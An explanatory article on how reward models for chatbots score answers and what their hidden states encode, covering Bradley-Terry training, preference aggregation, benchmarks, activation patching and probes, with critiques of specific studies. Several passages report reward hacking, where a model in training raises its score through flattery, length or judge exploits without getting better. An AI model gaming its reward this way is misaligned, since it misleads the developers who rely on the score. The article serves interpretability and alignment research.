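# What reward models represent internally about human values

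## How a reward model turns an answer into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, build reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. The developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a network to predict them, and then use the network's scores instead of asking people.

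The scores have several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to one prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, with no further training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering, where developers score candidate training examples and keep the best.

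A chatbot trained to raise the reward model's score will show more of whatever that score tracks. That could be accuracy, but it could also be length, which would make the chatbot long-winded. The score alone doesn't show which it tracks, so researchers examine what reward models encode internally about the things people value.

Scalar reward models, which return only a number, are no longer the only way to score an answer. Where a program can check the answer, by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against its tests, developers mostly use the program instead. It takes little compute and returns the same result every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that a model in training cannot raise its result through flattery, whereas a learned score is an approximation with errors the model can exploit. Open-ended helpfulness can't be checked this way. One substitute is a written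 rubric. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a language model first writes a list of criteria for the prompt, a second one answers yes or no on each, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Another substitute is the generative judge, a language model that writes out its assessment before giving a verdict.

Some large developers have moved to generative judges. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and now scores hard-to-verify tasks with rubrics and a generative judge, which is the same network that writes the answers. NVIDIA trained a generative judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing evidence that such judges generalise better than scalar models. But *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still finishes with a scalar model of eight billion parameters, after earlier stages that use code checks, rubrics and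 judges. The scalar stage comes last so that the chatbot spends little time training against a score it could exploit, and it raised the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scalar models are also convenient for researchers studying their internals, because the whole score passes through one vector.

### From hidden state to score

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. The base model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. An output layer then uses the last hidden state to predict the next token. Developers replace this output layer with a much smaller one, called the reward head.

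Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, lay out the computation. The prompt and the response enter as one sequence. The reward head ignores every hidden state except the one at the last layer and the final token, which can carry information from the entire text before it. Call that vector h. The reward is

r = w · h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights and b a constant. In a model of eight billion parameters h commonly has 4,096 entries, so the head multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers and adds up the results. The vector w is the reward direction: moving h along it raises the score, and moving h at right angles to it does nothing. (Some reward models carry several such heads, one each for qualities like correctness or safety.)

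A reward model learns its weights from preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the labeller chose. Suppose somebody asks whether to clean the bathroom with bleach and vinegar together. Answer A reads: "No. The acid in vinegar reacts with bleach and releases chlorine gas, which can injure the lungs. Use one product, rinse the surface, and only then use the other." Answer B reads: "Yes, the two work well together." The labeller picks A, which is the better answer and also about five times as long.

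Say the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts the gap into a probability that people prefer A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.0 − 0.5)) ≈ 0.82

The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, here −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller had picked B, the loss would have been −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Training adjusts the head, and usually the layers beneath it, to reduce the average loss. Each pair's influence on this adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeller rejected. That probability is 0.18 here and would be only 0.02 if the gap were 4 points, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on it.

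*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences between rewards. It also warns against reading a theory of value into the formula. Developers use Bradley-Terry because it gives a simple loss, and using it doesn't require that human values actually lie on a single scale.

### What the labels leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every answer to the bleach question would leave the loss unchanged, as would adding any other amount that depends only on the prompt. The constant b has no effect either, because it cancels in every pair. A score of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

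*Rufus-Air* illustrates how much the zero point of a reward model's scores can shift between datasets. Its developers ran one reward model on several public datasets. In Arena Human Preference, the chosen answers averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. This doesn't mean that the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are worse than the rejected ones in Arena Human Preference. The shift does no harm in the main uses of reward models, because best-of-n sampling compares answers to one prompt, and common reinforcement learning methods subtract the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026, *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*).

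A second kind of ambiguity is more serious: weights that reward different qualities can produce the same scores. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, one for accuracy and one for length. Answer A is (1, 1), answer B is (0, 0), and b is 0.5. With w = (1.5, 0), the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, and they depend only on accuracy. With w = (0, 1.5), the scores are the same, but they depend only on length. Any two weights that add up to 1.5 give these scores and therefore the same loss. Telling them apart requires a pair in which accuracy and length don't rise together, such as a long wrong answer and a short right one. Preference datasets do contain such pairs, but in Arena Human Preference the chosen answers are still longer on average, at 1,055 tokens compared with 624 for the rejected ones.

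In a real example from Huo and colleagues, the shorter answer scored higher. A reward model gave 1.23 to a short, correct statement about mitochondria and −0.92 to a longer one that was wrong about the biology. Either the difference in correctness or a preference for shorter answers would explain the gap.

More data does not always solve this problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for most kinds of data, more than one reward function remains compatible with even an unlimited supply of comparisons. Labellers' mistakes can help, because if people make more of them when two options are close in value, the error rate reveals the size of the gap, whereas perfectly consistent labellers would reveal only the order. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, and real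 labellers' mistakes may not.

### Whose preferences the score averages

In practice the labels come from many people, who hold different values and sometimes follow different instructions, and the reward model receives no information about who chose an answer or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then combines the labels by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by the average probability that a labeler prefers it to another candidate answer.

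Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poor students. Suppose 80% of users are well-off and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. On average, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But the labels record only which answer each user prefers, not how much the choice matters to them. Only 20% of the comparisons favour mentioning the grant, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is about 1.4 points below the reward for leaving it out.

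Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no learning algorithm can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it gets. But the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when disagreement amounts to the same random noise on every answer. Giving full weight to the strongest feelings would also be risky, because it would let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

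They then tested the effect on HH-RLHF, where labellers judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, on prompts built to trick chatbots into misbehaving. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time. The model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both sets did so 25.1% of the time. This last model's score is a compromise between two instructions, and the input doesn't include which one applied, so it would be a stretch to say that the model "represents harmlessness".

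Pooling can even produce preferences that no score fits. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a case with three answers in which people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. Under Bradley-Terry, each of these preferences requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69. The three gaps would then total 2.08, but gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best-fitting scores rate all three answers the same, which makes disagreement look like indifference. Dong and colleagues also show that a richer hidden state can make this worse, because it distinguishes more answers and so exposes more of these cycles.

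### Benchmarks and reward hacking

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers it has not seen. *RewardBench* (2024) established this format with prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Models average about 20 points less on its successor, by Malik and colleagues, which has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most of these prompts have one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. One domain, Ties, asks questions such as "name a color of the rainbow" and checks that the model gives correct answers similar scores. The best model in their table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is a scalar model that scored 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model since superseded, scored 79.5 as a judge.

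Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the models' benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. Benchmark scores were less predictive in reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained chatbots of about the same quality, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the chatbot. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

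One reason is reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. A benchmark contains answers collected beforehand, but training pushes the model toward whatever answers score highest, and those may be of a kind that no labeller ever compared. Reward hacking also happens with generative judges. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a chatbot trained against a specially trained judge rose to 803 on a reference rating and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a chatbot trained against the untuned judge had reached at the same step.

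### Three questions about any represented value

Suppose a researcher reports that a reward model represents safety, and offers as evidence that it scores answer A above answer B on the bleach question. Length would produce the same ranking. Three further questions help to sort out what such a claim amounts to:

1. Is the value decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can read it from the hidden state?
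2. Does the score use it, so that changing it inside the model changes the reward?
3. Does the link between value and score still hold on the answers that a chatbot produces after training against that score?

Decodability is the easiest to establish. The researcher collects hidden states for many safe and dangerous answers, fits a linear probe (a simple classifier) to them, and tests it on new answers. If the probe works, the hidden states contain the information, but it may have been there before preference training, since the base model may well have encoded some chemistry already.

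A successful probe also doesn't show that the information affects the score. In the two-number example with w = (0, 1.5), a probe could read accuracy perfectly from the first entry, but the reward would not depend on it. Li and colleagues found something similar in a real reward model, which gave similar or even reversed scores to opposite answers whose hidden states were clearly separated. They changed the training procedure so that answers with similar hidden states received similar rewards, and the resulting chatbots improved. The gain mostly vanished when they measured similarity by the scores instead, and when they shuffled the hidden states among the answers, the chatbot did worse than with the original training. Part of the gain probably came from ordinary similarity of meaning, because using the chatbot's own hidden states also helped, though less. The rest does suggest that the reward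 head discards information about preferences. To show that a score uses a given value, a researcher has to change that property alone inside the model and check whether the reward changes.

The hardest question to settle is whether the link survives training, and a fixed set of test answers is not enough. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove this for attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. A successful repair and one that only shifts the training pressure onto another flaw can produce identical results on every such test. They also saw this problem in practice when a length penalty shortened a chatbot's answers but made it overconfident, and it made more errors on open-ended factual questions. For the bleach question, the researcher would therefore have to train a chatbot against the score, sample its new answers, and check whether the highest-scoring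 ones still warn about the gas.

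## Tracing the score through the layers

Researchers can study where in the network a score forms before asking which values affect it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, two open reward models with eight billion parameters each, have 32 layers, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so the last hidden state is the sum of the token's starting vector and 64 block outputs.

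*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library built on this fact. The library adapts tools that researchers use to trace how a language model arrives at its next word. A reward model outputs only a single score, so the adapted tools trace movement along one vector, the reward direction w.

### Three tools

Layer projection applies the reward head before the network has finished its work. If h_l is the hidden state of the final token after layer l, the projected score is w · h_l + b. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, the constant cancels and the gap at layer l is

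D_l = w · (h_l(A) − h_l(B))

Nadaf summarises the curve by the depth at which D first reaches half its final value, expressed as a fraction of the total number of layers.

Component attribution splits the final score into one term per block:

r = w · e + Σ (w · a_l + w · m_l) + b

Here e is the starting vector, a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer l, and the sum runs over all layers. Subtracting B's terms from A's gives each block's share of the gap. The calculation takes about ten seconds per pair.

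Llama-based models normalise the last hidden state before it enters the head, dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. The sum is therefore exact only if the divisor stays fixed and the gains are part of w. Nadaf leaves both the divisor and the gains out of the projections, so the terms are not quite on the scale of the real score.

Activation patching intervenes in the network. The researcher

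1. runs the model on B and saves the output of one block,
2. runs the model on A, but overwrites that block's output with the saved one,
3. lets all later blocks recompute, and
4. records how far the score falls below A's normal score.

Repeating this for all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair on one data-centre GPU. Copying from the rejected answer into the chosen one, as here, is called noising, and the reverse is denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the direction matters. Noising finds blocks that are necessary for the score. If either of two blocks would be enough to produce the score, noising only one has no effect, so both look unimportant, whereas denoising would find both.

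### A network with three blocks

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y, which both start at 0. The reward direction is (0, 1) and b is 0, so the score is the final value of y. Answer A to the bleach question warns about chlorine gas and answer B doesn't. There is no normalisation, and the three blocks work as follows:

- Block 1 sets x to 1 if the answer warns about the gas.
- Block 2 adds 4x to y.
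- Block 3 subtracts a quarter of y.

Answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 0. The three tools give these results:

| Block | Gap after the block | Attribution | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Patching block 1 removes the warning signal and with it the entire preference score, but block 1's attribution is zero because its output x is at right angles to the reward direction. Block 2 contributes 4 points, but patching it lowers the score by only 3 because block 3 then has nothing to subtract. Attribution and patching agree for block 3 because no later block uses its output.

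*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls these quantities the direct effect and the total effect. The direct effect is what a block adds directly to the output, and the total effect also includes what later blocks do in response. Attribution measures something close to the direct effect, and patching measures the total effect.

### When the preference lines up with the head

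Nadaf ran the layer projection on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. The table shows the average depth at which the gap reached half its final size, and the average final gap in each model's own units.

| Quality | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
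| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half the gap appears only at about layer 29 of 32, whatever the quality. Nadaf considers this consistent with a single preference mechanism near the output. In ArmoRM, the gap appears earlier, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's design, which combines 19 separate scores using weights that depend on the prompt.

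That explanation of ArmoRM is doubtful, because the projection used the plain average of the 19 directions and left out the prompt-dependent weights. ArmoRM's depths may simply reflect the size of its final gaps, since both rise in the same order in the table. A hidden state that fluctuates from layer to layer can easily reach half of a small final gap by chance, and the measure counts the first crossing even if the gap then shrinks again. Four qualities are too few to be sure, but I expect much of the difference between the models would disappear if the measure required the gap to stay above half its final value.

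Skywork's late depth has a different weakness. Training fits w only to the last layer's hidden states, so an earlier layer may hold the preference in a direction that w misses, like x in the three-block network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) documents this in ordinary language models, not reward models. Linear probes at layer 2 already correlated with the model's preferences at about 0.6, but the direction that carried the preference settled only from about layer 26. A depth of 0.90 therefore marks the point where the preference lines up with the head. The model may have computed which answer is better much earlier, and a separate probe at each layer would be a fairer way to find out when.

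Attribution also points to the end of the network. Nadaf ranked the blocks by the absolute size of their contribution. In both models, the last MLP was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the two MLPs before it were in the top ten for 196 and 186 of the helpfulness pairs. ArmoRM's contributions were more scattered. For safety, the block that made its top ten second most often was an MLP in the first half of the network.

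The change in D from one layer to the next equals what that layer's two blocks contribute along w. The projection and the attribution therefore use the same numbers, so their agreement is not independent support for the late depth. Neither measures what an early block contributes through its effect on later blocks.

### Attribution against patching

Nadaf then compared attribution with patching across all 64 blocks, using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Individual values ranged from −0.45 (Skywork, helpfulness) to +0.13 (ArmoRM, correctness).

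On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points) but patching effects near zero. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention blocks about a third of the way up had the largest patching effects. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes, but nothing can compensate for damage to the early layers.

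The evidence for this is thin, because the comparison used only one pair per quality. Nadaf's p-values treat the 64 blocks of a network as the sample, so they don't show whether another pair would give a similar correlation. Studies of language models suggest that it might not. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary from input to input even with exact causal measurement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that rephrasing an input can change which components appear to matter, and that the field has largely moved from single examples to averages over many. Nadaf acknowledges the limitation but considers the general conclusion robust because it holds across six combinations of model and quality.

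The large effects of the early blocks are unsurprising, because the first MLP works on vectors that still represent little more than the individual words, so swapping its output comes close to swapping the text. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a language model, where early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The drop of 30.31 points is almost five times the average helpfulness gap of 6.4. If the patch had turned the chosen answer into the rejected one, the score would have fallen only by the gap between them. Unless this pair had an exceptionally large gap, the patch probably produced a jumble of the two texts that scored far below either.

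### Why the last MLP should not be near zero

Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last MLP. No attention or MLP block comes after it, so no parallel path can change in response to a change in its output. Attribution and patching therefore have to agree, as they do for block 3 in the three-block network. In Chinchilla, McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures correlated poorly everywhere except in the late layers, but Nadaf reports the most striking disagreement in those layers.

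Only the final normalisation could still hide the effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) show in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that removing a block's output often makes the hidden state smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. They estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the compensation they observed when they replaced single attention heads. The normalisation would have to compensate for far more to hide the last MLP's effect completely. Leaving b aside, suppose the chosen answer scores 20 and the patch removes 5.60 points. Scaling the remaining 14.4 back up to 20 would require the hidden state to shrink by 28%. If the answer scored below 5.60 but above zero, the remainder would be negative, and no amount of rescaling could restore the score.

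A more likely cause is how the library matches tokens. Two answers usually differ in length, and the library copies the saved output position by position until the shorter text ends. This changes nothing in the prompt, where both runs have processed the same words, but it pairs unrelated tokens in the answers.

In the bleach question, for example, answer A has 35 tokens and answer B has 8, counting each word and punctuation mark as a token. Patching from B into A overwrites only the values at A's first 8 tokens, "No. The acid in vinegar reacts with", and the other 27 tokens keep their own values. The score comes from token 35. Patching the last MLP has exactly zero effect on the score, however much that MLP contributes to it, because only attention moves information between tokens and no attention block follows, so the changes to the first 8 tokens can't reach token 35.

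The same mechanism would produce the entire pattern that Nadaf observed. A change in the first layer can reach the final token through 31 later attention blocks, while a change in the second-to-last layer can reach it through only one. Patching effects would therefore be smaller in layers closer to the output whenever the chosen answer is longer, even if the late blocks alone computed the score.

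If the rejected answer is longer, the final token of the chosen answer instead receives an output from the middle of the rejected one. Reward models have no training signal at such positions. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on a Skywork preference dataset and read its score halfway through each answer. The better answer had the higher score 51.1% of the time at the halfway point, barely above chance, and 92.6% of the time at the final token. Patching from such a position would add noise to the score and reveal little about what the block does.

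Misalignment remains a hypothesis without the lengths of the answers in Nadaf's pairs, and the missing normalisation in the attributions could explain part of the mismatch. A researcher could easily test this by copying the rejected answer's final token onto the chosen answer's final token and including the normalisation in the attribution. The two measures should then match for the last MLP, apart from the change in the divisor, and if they don't, there is an error in the code.

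For the other blocks, the method in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) could help. It labels stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and then compares effects role by role. For reward models, the roles might be the verdict, the reason and the closing advice. Answers to open-ended questions often lack this shared structure, so it would be better to write pairs for the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend inputs that differ only in one key fact. Nadaf regards preference pairs as ready-made material for patching, but a typical pair differs in length, tone and content, so a large effect doesn't reveal which difference caused it. Changing "releases chlorine gas" to "releases harmless gas" would keep the length nearly constant and isolate the safety claim.

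Nadaf's negative result now supports only the general warning that attribution is no substitute for intervention, which work on language models had already supported. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) patched the 45 components of a Chinchilla model with the largest direct effects and found that their total effects were only somewhat correlated with their direct effects. Nadaf also suggests that attribution and intervention disagree more sharply in reward models, but testing this would require comparing them over many pairs with matched tokens.

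### Cheaper estimates of patching

Such a comparison would be expensive. At half an hour per pair, patching every block for all 1,390 combinations of pair and model would occupy one GPU for about a month. Attribution patching is a faster alternative, and despite its name it differs from the component attribution above. It uses the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in a block's output, and multiplies it by the full difference between the two outputs:

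estimated effect = gradient · (output on B − output on A)

This gives the change in the score, so a fall is negative. The gradient passes through all later blocks, so it includes indirect effects. In the three-block network, where every step after the warning signal is linear, it gives changes of −3, −3 and +1, the same as real patching. Real networks are not linear, so a large swap can have quite different effects from a tiny one.

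Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the estimate's error comes from how later layers respond to the swap, rather than from the patched component. Earlier corrections used only the component's curvature, which was nearly uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network. Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the difference between the two outputs and H describes how the gradient changes. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the correction could be as large as the estimate.

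They tested the correction on language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the same family as Skywork's base model. On a task about which of two people receives an object, applying the correction in five steps reduced the error for the five most important components from 19.8% to 3.5%. On factual recall, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Judging whether an answer is correct probably has more in common with factual recall, so the correction may be least useful for studying how reward models judge correctness, which is what researchers most need it for.

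Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors follow a pattern. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error tended to go in the same direction across prompts. The method corrects for this by patching some components exactly on a few prompts, estimating each one's typical error, and subtracting it on other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. The gain applies to averages over many prompts, and a better version of Nadaf's comparison would need such averages. Both methods assume that the swap itself makes sense, and neither would fix misaligned tokens.

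### Concept directions

The tools so far locate the score but don't identify what it rewards. Nadaf used concept directions to investigate this. For each of six concepts, the library takes pairs of texts that differ in the concept, subtracts one text's last-layer hidden state from the other's, averages the differences and scales the result to length 1. It then measures the cosine between this direction and w. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

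In Skywork, agreement had the highest cosine at 0.34, followed by verbosity (0.32), helpfulness and formality (both 0.29), confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25). In ArmoRM, no concept exceeded 0.08. Nadaf also added each direction to the hidden state in varying amounts and recorded the score. In Skywork, the score rose almost perfectly linearly, by 1.00 point for each unit of agreement added.

The straight line provides little information beyond the cosine. By default, the library adds the direction at the last layer, where only the normalisation and the head remain. Adding α units of a direction there raises w · h by α times the length of w times the cosine, so a nearly straight line follows from the arithmetic. Nadaf's results fit this, since dividing each of Skywork's six slopes by its cosine gives a value between 2.8 and 3.0. The experiment confirms that the head would give a higher score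 for movement in the agreement direction, but not that the model uses a concept of agreement to judge answers.

The cosine of 0.34 between the agreement direction and w is smaller than Nadaf's description of a "near-pure linear copy" of agreement suggests. It is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But it corresponds to an angle of 70 degrees, and only about 12% of the squared length of the agreement direction lies along w.

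It is also odd that all six concepts have positive cosines of almost the same size, since confidence and hedging are near opposites. The directions may share a component unrelated to their labels. If the texts that displayed each concept were also fuller or better written, every direction would partly represent general text quality, and w would align with all of them. Subtracting the average of the six directions from each one would show how much of the alignment is specific to agreement.

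ArmoRM's low cosines are hard to interpret because they again use the average of its 19 directions. A concept could align well with one direction and still have a cosine near zero with the average. For either model, it would be more informative to add the agreement direction in a middle layer, where later blocks can still process it, and compare the change in score with the change from rewriting the same answer to agree more with the user.

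## What probes can read from the hidden states

Nadaf built concept directions by averaging the differences between texts. A linear probe instead fits its direction to labelled examples. For harmlessness, a researcher keeps the reward model frozen and fits a vector v and a constant c so that

P(harmless) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · h + c))

is high for the hidden states h of harmless answers and low for those of harmful ones. The reward direction w plays no part in this formula, so high accuracy on new answers shows only that harmlessness is decodable.

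A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If 90% of the answers have the same label, a probe that always gives that label is right 90% of the time. A probe with thousands of weights can also pick up accidental patterns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. It defines selectivity as the first probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones.

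Comparing selectivity between two models can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a network with random weights. Accuracy on this control therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

The choice of control also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates varied by position in the text, so a probe could have predicted success from a hidden state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The equivalent for reward models would be to shuffle labels among answers to the same prompt, which would show whether a probe's accuracy depends on the answer or only on the topic.

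### Six qualities, with and without preference training

Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a benchmark that fits a separate probe for each of six qualities of an answer. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades harm from 0 to 3. The labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer, which grades each from 0 to 4. The easy version of the benchmark merges the grades into two classes and the hard version into three. For helpfulness, the easy version counts grades 0 to 2 as unhelpful and 3 and 4 as helpful, while the hard version makes grade 2 a separate class. Each probe trains on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers and is tested on 1,000 or 1,038.

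The benchmark includes language models not trained as reward models, so it can indicate what preference training adds. The table shows percentage accuracy on the easy version. FsfairX is a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Skywork is one based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
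| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (untuned) | 77.1 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 87.6 | 78.3 | 71.8 |
| FsfairX | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (untuned) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 89.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 79.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |

FsfairX scores 4.6 points higher on average than the model it came from, but only 1.2 points higher on verbosity. The newer untuned Llama comes within 1.2 points of FsfairX's average without reward training. Some reward models do worse than an untuned relative. RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1 averages 67.6, compared with 68.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and scores 5.8 points lower on harmlessness.

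Huo and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that reward models "can effectively capture human preferences", but the last row of the table casts doubt on this.

### Probes that learned only the label frequencies

RM-Gemma-2B is a small reward model, but it beats Skywork on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A three-billion-parameter reward model built on a different base model, OpenLLaMA, matches all six of RM-Gemma-2B's scores to within 0.2 points. UltraRM-13B also has nearly the same six numbers, but five of them are in different columns, which looks like an error in the table. Eleven reward models score exactly 90.9 on complexity, and seven share the top verbosity score of 82.2.

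Probes on unrelated networks are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes unless they always give the same answer. They could easily learn to do this because 87% of the answers in the training data are labelled basic rather than expert, and 75% succinct rather than verbose. The helpfulness results fit this explanation. The "helpful" class is the same in both versions of the benchmark, so a probe that always answers "helpful" should score the same on both, and RM-Gemma-2B scores 71.7 on each.

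If these shared values are the scores of a constant answer, then constant answers average 74.4, above the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and only two points below FsfairX. On the five HelpSteer qualities, the constant answers average 78.4, FsfairX 75.0 and the untuned model 70.7. FsfairX scores below the constant answer on all five. URM-LLaMA-3-8B is one of the few clear exceptions, beating the constant answer by 3.6 points on helpfulness and 2.7 on correctness.

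The hidden states may contain the information even when a probe scores lower than always giving the same answer would. For correctness, about 60% of the training answers count as correct, but apparently 74.5% of the test answers do, so an informative probe would call too many answers incorrect. Training may also have stopped too early. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass in batches of 128, or only 77 to 115 updates.

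But the gains over untuned models become ambiguous, because a probe that moves from 70.7 towards 78.4 may distinguish good answers better or may just give the majority answer more often. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, would separate the two explanations, because any constant answer scores 50% on it.

Harmlessness is the exception, since a constant answer scores only about 54.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exceeds that by 25.9 points without reward training, and Skywork exceeds it by 34.5. So about three quarters of what the probe reads in Skywork was already readable before reward training. The instruct models had already been trained as chatbots, however, and part of the information may come from that training, since Gemma-2-27b, which has only been pretrained, scores 70.2 despite its size.

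Even on harmlessness, the probe may partly be classifying the prompt rather than the response. One of MRMBench's harmful examples answers a question about tracking another person's location, and one of its harmless examples is about bringing brownies to a school cake drive. A probe could classify both correctly from the question alone. The benchmark has no control that shuffles labels within a prompt, so its results don't rule this out.

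In the hard version, the classes for complexity and verbosity are more balanced, and the gains there are modest. Skywork scores 59.7 on complexity and 63.7 on verbosity, compared with 56.1 and 61.9 for the untuned Llama 3.1. Some results on the hard version look faulty. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B drops from 71.6 to 20.6 on coherence, although always answering "coherent" would score about 72.6 in both versions. Several other models, tuned and untuned, show similar drops on the same three qualities. A mismatch between the label codes used in training and testing is a more plausible explanation than so many models truly being far worse than a constant guess, and it would make averages on the hard version difficult to compare.

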